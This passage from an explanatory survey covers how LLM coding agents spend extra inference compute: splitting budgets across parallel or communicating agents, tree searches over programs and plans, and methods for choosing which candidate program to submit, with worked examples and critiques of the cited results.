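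Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, measured when a run stops being worth continuing. They used tasks that score every submission, such as packing shapes tightly into a rectangle, and converted the scores to Elo ratings, which chess uses to express how often one player beats another. If one side makes n independent attempts and the other makes m, the best attempt is equally likely to be any of the n + m. The first side therefore wins with probability n/(n + m), which gives

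`Elo advantage = 400 × log10(n/m)`

Making ten times as many independent attempts therefore always adds 400 points. Liu and colleagues compared this rate with the gains of four agents, each working on 14 problems for up to 100 million tokens per session. At first, several agents gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, but by the largest budgets all four gained less than that across all the problems combined.

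For Kimi K2.7 on the packing task, the crossover came at 38 million tokens. Splitting 100 million tokens among three independent sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. These results come from a few sessions on one task, though a second benchmark also favoured an intermediate split. The crossover varied between tasks, so a user would have to measure it before applying the rule.

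Progress does not have to slow in this way during long revision. In programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days, the strongest human competitors gained more from later doublings of time than from earlier ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents commit early to one approach and become less and less able to abandon it.

Some methods limit the length of each chain for this reason. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) proposes clearing the conversation when debugging stops helping and starting from scratch with the remaining attempts. Olausson and colleagues' best setting was similar, with many drafts and one repair each. S* also revises several independent drafts before choosing one, and tree search chooses during the search whether to branch or revise.

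### Attempts that share their progress

Parallel attempts can also exchange information while they run. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave identical agents a shared directory with a log of their findings, failures and scores. Each agent had to start with a different approach and could adopt another agent's only after seeing a clearly better result.

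They first tested this on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. Teams of three Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 4.6% of games, about as many as 13 independent agents would have solved. Teams of five solved 8.0%, which matched 33 independent agents. Both team sizes did as well as groups of independent agents at least four times as large. Each team member wrote more than an independent agent, but matching a team of five still took independent agents 4.9 times as many output tokens. These averages depend on very few games, since the five-agent teams only ever solved four of the 25, and two of those accounted for over 80% of their successes.

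A simple model explains how sharing can help. Suppose a game has two levels. Agent A needs one hour for the first and five for the second, and agent B needs five and one. Working alone, each takes six hours. If they share solutions, A finishes the first level after an hour and B finishes the second an hour later. In general,

`team time = sum over levels of the fastest agent's time`

`independent time = smallest total time of any one agent`

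The team can never be slower in this model, which assumes that sharing has no overhead and that agents can recognise real progress. The team has no advantage if the task has only one stage.

A coding task shows the same process. Twenty teams of three agents and 60 single agents wrote programs for the packing problem, so both groups had the same total working time. The best team scored 0.945 and the best single agent 0.883. In the winning team, one agent proposed placing pieces where they touched the most occupied cells, but its code was too slow. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the message in the log and made it fast enough to use. A third extended it to count contact with the walls.

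Independent agents did better than communicating agents when computing time was short. On ARC-AGI-3, they led until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. On two games, five communicating agents that split one agent's allowance of moves did worse than a single agent with the whole allowance.

Teams also had no clear advantage on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks where agents often can't tell whether a partial solution is an improvement. One agent solved 52.5% of tasks, a team of two solved 60.7%, and two independent agents had a pass@2 of 62.4%. Park and colleagues count this as a case where communication did not beat independent attempts. But pass@2 counts a task as solved if either result passes the hidden tests, while a team submits only one result. The team may therefore be the better choice for a user who can't tell which of two independent results is better, though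 the experiment ran too few team trials (two per task) to establish this.

Sharing brings back the problem of anchoring, because agents that copy each other stop exploring. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, therefore divided their agents into separate teams. They ran Qwen3.8-27B agents for 12 hours each on 12 tasks, including writing fast GPU code and formal proofs. The best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. It also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tried one.

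The explanation is that communication raises the average result while separate teams preserve some variety. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

`expected best of N = μ + σ × a(N)`

where a(N) is about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts about 82 for the best of 100 agents and 92 for the best of ten teams. The measured advantage was somewhat larger than this.

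Each task had only 10 or 11 team runs, so each "best of ten teams" result is close to a single observation. A scorer also rated every submission, which made it easy to pick the best team. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between the teams would itself be a problem without a scorer.

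## Tree search over programs and plans

Olausson and colleagues had to fix in advance how many drafts a model would write and how many repairs each draft would get. Tree search uses the scores of earlier candidates to decide, at each step, whether to improve one of them or start a new one. Most versions for code adapt Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), best known from the Go program AlphaGo. These methods often beat a single attempt by a wide margin, but their advantage over repeated sampling is much less certain and depends on how well the tests separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

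### One round of the search

The root of the tree holds the task, and every other node holds something the model produced from its parent, such as a plan or a program. In each round, the software first selects a node by starting at the root and repeatedly moving to the most promising child until it reaches a node without children. The model then expands that node by writing several children for it. The software evaluates each new child, usually by running a program on the public tests. It then backs up the score, adding it to the record of every node on the path to the root so that the next selection can use it.

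Tree searches for code evaluate a partial program by having the model write the rest. A search in a board game can evaluate a position by making random moves until the game ends, but random tokens would almost never complete a working program.

Selection has to balance children that have scored well against children that the search has hardly tried. The usual rule, the upper confidence bound or UCB, adds a bonus to each child's mean score:

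`UCB = mean score + C × sqrt(ln(parent's visits) / child's visits)`

The bonus shrinks as a child gets more visits, and the constant C sets its size. Suppose C is 1.4 and the parent has had 12 visits, 10 to one child and 2 to another.

| Child | Mean score | Visits | Bonus | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 10 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Second | 0.4 | 2 | 1.56 | 1.96 |

The search tries the second child next. Its programs have scored worse so far, but two results are weak evidence. If that child's mean stays at 0.4, it will get five tries in a row before the search goes back to the first child. A search limited to ten or twenty programs therefore has little chance to concentrate on its best branch.

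### What a node can hold

Designs differ mainly in what they store in a node and how they score it. In PG-TD (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), each node stores the first tokens of a program. For `get_positive`, a node could hold `return [x for x in l if x`, and its children could continue with `>` or `>=`, which is the difference between candidates A and B. LATS (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) stores whole programs. When one fails, the model writes a reflection on the error, and LATS includes it in the prompt for later attempts.

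*RethinkMCTS* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2024) searches over reasoning steps. Each path through its tree is a chain of short thoughts about how to solve the task, and at each new node the model writes a program from the whole chain. PlanSearch also searches over plans in ordinary language before writing code. SWE-Search applies MCTS to agents that repair real software. Each node must represent the state of the agent's work, including the files it has edited, so going back to an earlier node means restoring those files. A half-finished repair may not pass any new tests, so test results alone are a poor guide to its progress.

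*GRAPHAHA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tree with a graph, so that different routes to the same program end at one shared node.

| System | A node holds | Its score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| PG-TD | The first tokens of a program | Public tests, run on a completed version |
| LATS | A whole program | Tests, including some that the model writes |
| RethinkMCTS | A chain of reasoning steps | Public tests, plus the model's own rating if the program passes them all |
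| GraphAHA | The task, a plan or a whole program | The share of public tests passed |

Li, Xia and colleagues found that with GPT-3.5-turbo, searching over reasoning steps, as their RethinkMCTS does, worked better than searching over tokens, lines or whole programs. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5-turbo solved 70.1% of tasks in a single attempt, 76.2% with PG-TD, 79.9% with LATS and 89.0% with RethinkMCTS. The differences were much smaller with GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, which solved 87.2% in a single attempt, 93.3% with LATS and 94.5% with RethinkMCTS, only two problems more than LATS. Each tree search had up to 16 rounds, but the comparison has no baseline that draws 16 independent programs, so it can't show that tree search is better than sampling.

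RethinkMCTS also changes the selection rule. It records the highest score found below a node instead of the mean, which makes sense for code because the user needs only one good program. It also multiplies the exploration bonus by the model's estimate of how reasonable a step is. When a program fails a public test, RethinkMCTS runs it piece by piece and records how the variables change. The model uses this record to rewrite its latest thought. Earlier thoughts stay unchanged because the search has already scored them.

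The scoring rule has a flaw. A program that fails a public test scores the share it passes, while a program that passes them all scores

`0.8 + 0.2 × the model's rating`

If the rating runs from 0 to 1, a program that passes every test can score as little as 0.8, less than a program that fails one test in ten.

GraphAHA merges duplicate programs during search. If the model writes the same program three times, an ordinary tree search stores three nodes, tests each and may try to repair all three. GraphAHA strips comments and formatting from each program, compares its structure with earlier ones and merges any that match. It then passes their scores back along every route that led to the merged program. At the root, the search chooses between writing a program directly, sketching a plan first, and returning to earlier work. It scores a plan only after the model has turned it into a program.

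With two open coding models on LiveCodeBench and CodeContests, GraphAHA's pass@1 was on average 4.1 points higher than that of AB-MCTS, the strongest earlier method. This gain was measured with visible tests and may not carry over to hidden ones.

### Going wider or deeper

Standard MCTS adds a fixed number of children each time it expands a node. In *Wider or Deeper?*, Inoue, Misaki and colleagues (2025) argue that this wastes the main strength of repeated sampling, which is that a model can always write another program from the same prompt. Their method from Sakana AI, adaptive branching MCTS (AB-MCTS), gives every node an extra child called GEN, which stands for "generate a new child".

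In AB-MCTS, choosing GEN at the root produces a new program from the task, while choosing it below an existing program produces another revision of that program. Always choosing GEN at the root would be repeated sampling, and always revising the latest program would be sequential revision. AB-MCTS can switch between the two after every result.

UCB can't score a GEN node, which has no children and so no visits to count. AB-MCTS uses Thompson sampling instead. For each option, it keeps a probability distribution for the score of the next program, draws one random value from that distribution, and then takes the option with the highest draw. An option with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets chosen even if its average score is low.

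Inoue and colleagues built several versions. One uses beta distributions, which cover the range from 0 to 1 and have two parameters, both starting at 0.5. A program that passes a share r of the public tests adds r to the first parameter and 1 − r to the second.

Suppose three fresh programs have passed 0%, 50% and 50% of the public tests, and two revisions have passed 75% each. The distribution for another fresh program is Beta(1.5, 2.5), with a mean of 0.375, and for another revision it is Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.667. The revision gets the higher draw 81% of the time, so the chance that the search writes a fresh program next is about 19%. If it revises instead, it uses the same kind of draw to choose among the existing programs.

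Another version, AB-MCTS-M, shares information between branches. It assumes that

`score = overall average + branch effect + noise`

where a branch consists of a program and everything derived from it. A GEN node counts as a new branch with no results. The other branches determine its expected score, but its own effect is unknown, so its distribution is usually wider. This encourages the search to keep trying new programs.

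### Results at 128 generations

Inoue and colleagues tested each method with 128 model calls per task on LiveCodeBench, CodeContests and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a program must reproduce the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. On the two coding benchmarks, public tests guided the search and hidden tests scored the chosen program, so the results are submitted accuracies. ARC-AGI allows two answers per puzzle. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

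| Benchmark and model | Repeated sampling | Standard MCTS | AB-MCTS, range of three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 37.8 | 36.7 | 38.7–39.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 40.7 | 43.2 | 42.3–43.0 |
| CodeContests, GPT-4o | 37.9 | 37.5 | 40.2–40.6 |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.2 | 43.8 | 43.4–44.8 |
| ARC-AGI, GPT-4o | 15.0 | 9.0 | 12.3–14.0 |
| ARC-AGI, DeepSeek-V3 | 18.6 | 14.0 | 16.0–18.3 |

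All three versions of AB-MCTS beat repeated sampling on both coding benchmarks, but never by more than 2.7 points. Standard MCTS beat all three versions on LiveCodeBench with DeepSeek-V3. On ARC-AGI, repeated sampling came first with both models. The paper's claim that AB-MCTS outperforms the alternatives is based on its average rank across the six comparisons, which counts a lead of 0.1 points as much as a lead of 3.

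Some of these differences may be due to chance. The CodeContests scores are averages of three runs on 165 problems. If running a search twice and keeping the better result would solve another 5% of the problems, the standard error of a difference between two methods is 1.4 points by the variance formula given earlier. The largest gain is then just under two standard errors.

The budget also affects the comparison. With GPT-4o, AB-MCTS pulled ahead at 8 calls on LiveCodeBench but only at 32 or more on CodeContests. When Inoue and colleagues extended the DeepSeek-V3 searches on ARC-AGI to 512 calls, AB-MCTS kept improving substantially between 200 and 500 calls, while repeated sampling levelled off and fell behind. A user limited to three or ten attempts would see little of this advantage.

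Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports a similar pattern on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of 120 puzzles. With 250 calls to OpenAI's o4-mini, AB-MCTS found a correct program for 27.5% of puzzles and repeated sampling for 23% (both pass@250), a difference of about five puzzles. The gap widened after about 50 calls.

A version that also chose among three different models found correct programs for more than 30% of the tasks. It solved only 19.2% when it had to choose two answers to submit, because it did not always select the correct programs it had found.

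Inoue and colleagues also compared AB-MCTS-M with simpler methods on three machine-learning competitions, which score each program on a continuous scale. AB-MCTS-M came first in two and a close second in the third, while the best simpler method varied by competition. Adaptive search should help most in this situation, because nobody knows beforehand whether fresh attempts or revisions will work better on a given task. However, they ran each method only once per competition.

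In practice, AB-MCTS builds shallow trees. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026), which presents a competing method, tested it on 175 LiveCodeBench tasks, with 100 new nodes per task, and found that over 95% of the nodes were in the first three levels. The paper describes this as a weakness and attributes it to feedback that tells the model only whether a program passed, although Inoue and colleagues describe feedback that can include execution results and errors.

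But a shallow tree may be sensible, since revisions often bring little improvement. In those cases, Thompson sampling should favour new drafts.

### Trees against sampling at equal cost

Two searches that make the same number of model calls can differ in compute and running time. A call that revises a program has to include the program and its test results, so its prompt is longer. Independent samples can also be generated in parallel, whereas a tree search has to wait for scores before choosing its next step. Thompson sampling reduces the waiting because the search can draw several choices at once.

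Inoue and colleagues acknowledge these advantages of sampling but measure only the number of model calls. They found that AB-MCTS often reached repeated sampling's best score on the coding benchmarks with substantially fewer calls, which may offset some of those advantages.

*ReMCTS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports costs more fully. Its search tree stores whole programs. When a program fails, the model records the error, its likely cause and a possible repair. Later prompts include the most recent records from the same branch and two relevant ones from anywhere in the tree, which should help the model avoid repeating mistakes from other branches. A search runs for up to eight rounds, with up to five new programs in each.

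ReMCTS was tested with five models on HumanEval and on 427 tasks from MBPP, making ten pairs of model and benchmark. In one setting, the search could run visible tests, which were the worked examples in HumanEval prompts and the first test of each MBPP task. In that setting, ReMCTS beat a single attempt in eight pairs, tied in one and lost in one. Across all ten pairs, the share of tasks solved rose from 69.4% with a single attempt to 77.6% with ReMCTS.

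Without visible tests, the search relied on weaker evidence, such as whether the function had the right name, whether it passed tests written by the model, and a model's review of the code. It beat a single attempt in five pairs, tied in one and lost in four. Qwen3-14B lost 4.3 points on HumanEval and 6.6 on MBPP. One of its MBPP searches accepted a wrong program that had failed some of the model's own tests, because the other checks and an overly favourable review outweighed those failures.

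The 8.2-point gain with visible tests doesn't measure the tree's effect alone. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out that the single attempts had neither the tests nor the extra computation. On MBPP, a test can also show the required form of the answer when the one-sentence description leaves it unclear.

A fairer comparison withheld the visible tests from every method. Best-of-32 samples 32 independent programs and chooses one using model-written tests. Reflexion-16 revises a single program up to 16 times. The table shows their results on MBPP and the total time for all 427 tasks.

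| Model and method | Solved | Calls per task | Tokens per task | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ReMCTS | 66.7% | 19.7 | 10,295 | 1,980 s |
| Qwen3-8B, Best-of-32 | 60.0% | 44.7 | 8,290 | 1,502 s |
| Qwen3-8B, Reflexion-16 | 62.3% | 17.1 | 15,777 | 903 s |
| Qwen3-32B, ReMCTS | 70.5% | 19.7 | 9,735 | 3,053 s |
| Qwen3-32B, Best-of-32 | 64.2% | 33.0 | 8,600 | 2,232 s |
| Qwen3-32B, Reflexion-16 | 69.1% | 12.4 | 11,072 | 1,147 s |

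Which method is more efficient depends on whether one counts calls, tokens, time or money. With Qwen3-32B, ReMCTS made 40% fewer calls than Best-of-32 and cost about 5% less, but it used 13% more tokens and took 37% longer. Reflexion-16 solved six fewer tasks than ReMCTS with the same model but took little more than a third of the time.

ReMCTS beat Best-of-32 by more than six points with both models, but this is weaker evidence for tree search than the margin suggests, because Best-of-32 did worse than a single attempt. A single attempt solved 64.2% of tasks with the smaller model and 71.9% with the larger. With the larger model, it also beat ReMCTS.

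Poor selection can't fully explain the weak sampling results. In a smaller trial with eight samples per task, only 61.8% of tasks for Qwen3-8B and 63.5% for Qwen3-32B had at least one correct program. Even a perfect choice among the eight programs would have done worse than one direct attempt. The sampling baseline must have produced worse programs than the direct attempt did, perhaps because of its higher temperature (0.7 instead of 0.2) or a different prompt. Tree search's advantage over this baseline doesn't establish that it is better than well-run sampling.

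Wang, Huang and colleagues also compared ReMCTS with a single path of revisions when both could use visible tests. With each of the three models they tried, ReMCTS scored higher on HumanEval, by 1.8 to 7.3 points, but lower on MBPP, by 7.7 to 13.1 points.

In this setting, every program that the single-path and memory-free tree searches accepted also passed the hidden tests, for all three models and both benchmarks. This is surprising on MBPP, where the search has access to one test, and it raises the possibility that hidden information leaked into the feedback.

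The memory-free tree had the same search budget as ReMCTS but no records of earlier failures. With visible tests, ReMCTS beat it in all six comparisons, by 5.1 points on average, while using about 4% more tokens overall. The records may not be the main reason, because the memory-free tree also lacked some other parts of ReMCTS. Removing only the records shared between branches lowered the score by 1.6 points on average in the same six comparisons, and removing only those from the current branch made almost no difference.

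### Searching with a better judge

Repeated sampling uses scores only once, to choose which program to submit. Tree search also uses them throughout to decide where to direct the remaining compute, so a misleading score can waste later work too. Its usefulness therefore depends on how accurate the scores are, as Chen, White and colleagues say in the title of a 2024 paper, *When Is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning? It Depends on the Discriminator*. A discriminator is a kind of verifier that separates good candidates from bad ones.

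Suppose a search has to choose between a sound plan and a flawed one four times in a row, and never returns to a branch it has left. If its scores favour the sound plan 95% of the time, it makes all four choices correctly 81% of the time. At 80%, this falls to 41%, and at 60% to 13%. MCTS can recover from a wrong choice by going back to a neglected branch, but it needs a later score to reveal the mistake. That may never happen when a program like candidate C passes the public tests.

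In *AdverMCTS*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much weak tests hurt tree search. They ran the same search over reasoning steps twice, once with up to five public tests and once with the full hidden test suite. They then built a search that looks for better tests while it writes programs. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved, out of 300 from each of two contest benchmarks.

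| Search | APPS | TACO |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 25.7 | 21.0 |
| Best of 16 independent programs | 36.3 | 24.3 |
| Tree with public tests | 43.4 | 31.0 |
| AdverMCTS | 49.7 | 38.0 |
| Tree with hidden tests | 55.3 | 43.7 |

Better tests raised the tree search's score by about 12 points on both benchmarks, with the same model and search method. Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary search often generates a correct program but fails to select it. This is probably part of the explanation, but the hidden tests also guided the search and gave the model feedback, so they may have helped the model write correct programs it would not otherwise have written.

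AdverMCTS narrows the gap with two trees. The first, the solver, searches for programs and adds those that pass the public tests to a pool. The second, the attacker, searches for inputs on which programs in the pool disagree. Its nodes hold testing strategies, such as trying an empty list or a very large number, and the model turns each strategy into several concrete inputs. AdverMCTS runs the pooled programs on these inputs and keeps the input that best divides the pool.

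For `get_positive`, candidates A and C would both enter the pool. An attacker that tried decimals might propose [0.5, -1, 2.7]. A and C return different outputs for this input, so at least one of them is wrong. The model then acts as an arbiter and decides from the task and both outputs which is correct. If it chooses A's output, the input and that output become a new test. C fails this test, so the solver lowers the score of the reasoning that led to C. Later programs must also pass the test to enter the pool.

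The method misses errors that every program in the pool shares. If they all cut off the decimals, for example, their outputs agree and the attacker finds nothing. The arbiter can also choose the wrong output. On TACO, 79.9% of the tests it labelled were valid, compared with 37.9% when the software took the most common output. The low second figure means that most programs in a pool often shared the same wrong answer.

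In a separate check, the new tests caught 165 (57%) of 291 wrong programs that had passed the public tests, but they also rejected 16% of the correct ones. These figures imply that the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from about 48% to 65%. The roughly one-third that were still wrong limit what further sampling can achieve.

The comparison with independent sampling is again imperfect. AdverMCTS beat the best of 16 samples by more than 13 points on both benchmarks, but each of its 16 rounds uses several model calls to generate reasoning steps, a program and often some tests. With the same number of tokens, a sampling baseline could have drawn more programs or tested them more thoroughly. However, Li, Liu and colleagues report that AdverMCTS with 16 rounds solved more tasks than a baseline search with 32 rounds, and used fewer tokens.

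Part of the gain comes from tests that can be found without a second tree. When the attacker sampled test ideas independently instead of searching for them, the system solved 45.7% of APPS problems and 34.0% of TACO problems. The full attacker added 4 points to each. When the attacker could not see the programs in the pool, the system solved only 46.0% and 34.7%, because the attacker wrote generic tests instead of tests that would distinguish those programs.

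Raising the attacker's budget from one round to two increased accuracy on the hardest APPS problems from 31% to 36%, but larger budgets brought little improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer attack produces more doubtful tests, because it rewards disagreement between programs even when the input is invalid. Like the solver, the attacker can then find candidates that score well but are wrong.

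## Choosing which program to hand in

However a search produces its candidates, it has to end by submitting one of them. The recovered share measures how much of the possible gain this choice keeps:

`recovered share = (submitted accuracy − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1)`

Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@8 of 60%, and the program chosen from eight is correct on 52% of tasks. The selector gained 12 of the 20 points that a perfect choice would have gained, so the recovered share is 60%. Picking at random recovers 0% on average, and a selector that does worse than random has a negative share. Choosing among 100 Codex programs by average log-probability recovered about 17%.

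Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) call the same quantity oracle-gap recovery in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. Calculating it requires pass@k for the same candidates, which many papers on selection leave out. It also doesn't measure the absolute gain. Recovering 90% of a two-point gap adds 1.8 points, while recovering 40% of a twenty-point gap adds 8.

### Four candidates and three tests

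The `get_positive` example shows how the main selectors work. The table adds a fourth candidate, D, which uses Python's `filter` function and behaves exactly like A. The first two tests are the examples in the prompt, and a model wrote the third input.

| Candidate | First example | Second example | Output for [0.5, -1, 2.7] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (keeps numbers above zero) | pass | pass | [0.5, 2.7] |
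| B (also keeps zero) | pass | fail | [0.5, 2.7] |
| C (converts to integers) | pass | pass | [0, 2] |
| D (same behaviour as A) | pass | pass | [0.5, 2.7] |

Filtering on public tests removes B. A random choice among the other three is right two times out of three.

AlphaCode filtered its programs in this way and then clustered the remaining ones. A separate model wrote new inputs without expected outputs, and programs that gave the same outputs on every new input went into the same group. Here A and D form one group and C another. AlphaCode submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, until it had used its ten submissions. The idea is that correct programs must all give the same outputs, while incorrect ones can be wrong in many different ways.

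CodeT (2022) has the model write complete tests with expected outputs, then groups the programs that pass the same tests. In its basic form, a group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. If the model had generated all three tests in the table with correct expected outputs, A and D would score 2 × 3 = 6, while B and C would score 2 each.

S* looks for inputs that separate particular candidates, as the attacker in AdverMCTS does. It first repairs each program using the public tests, then compares the programs in pairs on inputs that a model generates to tell them apart. The model receives both outputs and selects one as correct.

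All three methods can fail when several candidates make the same mistake. Suppose the fourth candidate is E instead of D, and E converts to integers just as C does. The largest group now contains C and E, so a clustering system that can submit only one program gets the task wrong. AlphaCode would have got it right on its second submission. CodeT gives C and E a score of 2 × 2 = 4 and A a score of 1 × 3 = 3, so it chooses a wrong program even though every test is correct. Selecting the program that passes the most tests would have given A.

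The tests can contain the same mistake as the programs. A model that treats `get_positive` as returning integers may write [0, 2] as the expected output for the decimals. C and E then pass all three tests, and A fails one. S* doesn't guard against this either if the same model judges the outputs. The experiments with AdverMCTS suggest that such shared mistakes are common on hard contest problems.

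### Finding the inputs with a fuzzer

Using a model to write inputs and compare programs can take more compute than writing the programs. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of this work with a fuzzer, a tool that repeatedly alters inputs and keeps those that make a program run a new part of its code. The method, DiffCodeGen, needs no public tests.

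The model writes 18 candidates, and the software runs a fuzzer on one of them for a minute. It then runs all 18 on the inputs the fuzzer kept. The distance between two programs is the share of these inputs on which they behave differently. On the three inputs in the table, A and D have a distance of 0, A and B a distance of 1/3, and B and C a distance of 2/3. The software divides the candidates into two clusters by repeatedly merging the closest ones, takes the larger cluster, and submits its medoid, the program with the smallest total distance to the others in it. In the example, this is A or D.

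DiffCodeGen selects a program without any model calls when the task requires a complete program that reads text input. If the task requires a function, DiffCodeGen uses one extra model call to generate a short driver that turns the fuzzer's random bytes into arguments. This driver failed to run on 3% to 8% of function tasks, and DiffCodeGen then submitted the program it would have fuzzed.

On one version of LiveCodeBench, DiffCodeGen raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 40.9% to 54.4% and GPT-5-nano's from 88.5% to 91.2%. On a later version, three models gained between 1.5 and 5.7 points. A variant of S* without public tests scored 47.7% with GPT-4o-mini and took 9.9 hours, compared with 22 minutes for DiffCodeGen. Voting with model-written tests beat DiffCodeGen for one of the seven models compared, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (50.8% against 47.9%). These results don't include pass@18,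 so the share of the gap between pass@1 and pass@18 that was recovered is unknown.

Most of the gain came from choosing a central program rather than from clustering. With GPT-4.1-nano, a single attempt solved 47.4% of tasks, the medoid of all 18 candidates solved 53.4%, and the medoid of the larger cluster solved 54.4%. Clustering therefore raised the number solved by only five, out of 511 tasks. Each additional candidate also helped less, with 51.9% of tasks solved from four candidates and 53.8% from eight.

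A fuzzer can find a difference between two programs but can't determine which is right. He, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method will choose a wrong program with high confidence when most candidates contain the same mistake or when the task has several reasonable interpretations. It also works poorly for functions that need complicated inputs, such as database connections, and for programs whose output depends on chance or the time of day.

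### Training a model to write better tests

A useful test must be sound, meaning that correct programs pass it, and discriminating, meaning that some wrong program fails it. Tests with simple inputs are usually sound but catch few wrong programs. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model for these two properties in turn, a method they call Test Cases Scaling (TCS).

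One model learns both to solve problems and to write tests. In the first stage, it reads a problem and one of its own recent programs, then writes a test. It earns a reward if a known correct solution passes the test and the test isn't copied from the prompt. In the second stage, the program it reads is always wrong, and it earns a reward only if the correct solution passes the test and the wrong program fails. Starting with the second stage didn't work because an untrained model almost never wrote such a test, so it had almost no rewards to learn from.

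One of the resulting tests is for a problem about a football match. The program gets a few scores from the match in order and has to find the largest possible number of times the score was level, including 0:0. The model wrote a test with the scores 0:0, 2:2 and 3:3. The right answer is four (0:0, 1:1, 2:2 and 3:3), but the wrong program counted 2:2 twice and answered five.

To choose among 32 candidate programs, the trained model writes one test for each. The software then runs every candidate on all 32 tests and submits the candidate that passes the most. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench.

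| Selection method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 28.6% | 37.0% |
| Reward model | 42.7% | 43.0% |
| The model's own tests | 43.0% | 48.8% |
| Public tests, then reward model | 46.2% | 53.4% |
| Public tests, then the model's own tests | 46.2% | 54.8% |

Before training, adding the model's own tests to the public tests raised the result by less than 0.2 points, from 46.0%. On TACO with 16 candidates, the trained model's tests added 3.1 points to the result from public tests, but only 0.9 when the model was trained for soundness alone.

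Choosing a program with weak tests can bring little gain or even lower accuracy. On TACO, an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 5.6% of problems in one attempt and 5.8% when it used its own tests to choose among 16 programs, although a reward model reached 12.7% in the same setting. Xu and colleagues also tried tests from CodeRM-8B, a separate model built for writing them. Choosing with these tests lowered the trained 7-billion-parameter model's TACO score from 24.1% for a single attempt to 23.7%. CodeRM-8B had been trained on another model's tests, not on this model's mistakes.

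More tests help only slightly. Four tests per candidate raised the trained model's LiveCodeBench score from 48.8% to 50.5%. Each test uses about a third as many tokens as a candidate, so 32 candidates with one test each use about as many tokens as 42 candidates without tests, and 32 candidates with four tests each use about as many as 74. Xu and colleagues prove that counting passed tests becomes reliable with enough independent tests, provided that the tests expose each wrong program more often than they contain errors. Tests from one model are unlikely to be fully independent, which may explain the small gain. It may also be small because many of the remaining problems had no correct candidate.

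Training the test-writer also requires a known correct solution for every training problem. Such solutions are plentiful for programming contests and much harder to find for other kinds of software.

### Judges and reward models

A judge is a language model that reads the candidates and chooses between them, while a reward model is trained to give each one a numerical score. Both can work without running the code, so they may favour a program that only looks right.

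At the extreme, a selector can be based only on how natural the code is. In *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested one that chose the patch whose added lines were most predictable to a small language model. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 390 of 500 issues, compared with 388 expected from random choice. On Defects4J, a set of Java bugs, its choices passed the tests for 30 of 371 bugs, compared with about 47 expected from random choice.

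A judge that compares candidates carefully can do much better. Sunkaraneni and colleagues generated eight patches with GPT-5.4 nano for each issue in SWE-bench Verified. A critic first read each patch alone and voted on whether it fixed the issue. Patches with enough favourable votes entered a tournament, in which a comparator read two patches at a time and chose the better one. Because presentation order tends to affect judges' choices, the comparator saw each pair in both orders, and a patch won only if the comparator chose it both times. The patch with the most wins was submitted.

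A single attempt solved 67.0% of issues. The eight patches included a correct one for 79.0%, and the submitted patch was correct for 76.4%, so selection recovered 78% of the gap between 67.0% and 79.0%. The 67.0% comes from a separate run, but this changes the share little. If the eight attempts had averaged 65% or 69%, the share would be 81% or 74%, respectively.

Of the issues this system failed to fix, 89% had no correct patch among the eight, so better judging could add at most 2.6 points. Generating 16 patches instead of eight raised the share of issues with at least one correct patch only to 79.2%.

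Comparison worked better than separate scoring because scores often tie. On a set of mathematics problems, candidates tied for the critic's top score in 56% of cases with two candidates and 93% with eight. But comparison takes more calls. Eight patches form 28 pairs, so comparing each pair in both orders takes 56 calls, before any repeated votes.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that a majority of enough independent votes from even a weak comparator will nearly always be right, provided that it prefers the correct candidate in every correct–incorrect pair with a probability above one half. If that probability is 59%, about 80 votes give a 95% chance of the right result. But an average of 59% across pairs isn't enough, because the comparator might be right every time on some pairs and wrong every time on others, and more votes wouldn't correct the second group. In their experiment, one vote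 per pair gave 75.5%, three gave 76.2%, and further votes added little.

Giving the comparator better information can help even when repetition doesn't. Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a set of patches by Qwen3.6-27B fixed and let the comparator see the project's code as well as the patches. Its accuracy on correct–incorrect pairs, with ties counted as half, rose from 54% to 59%. The submitted patch was correct for 69.6% of issues, up from 67.0%, and the recovered share rose from 24% to 40%.

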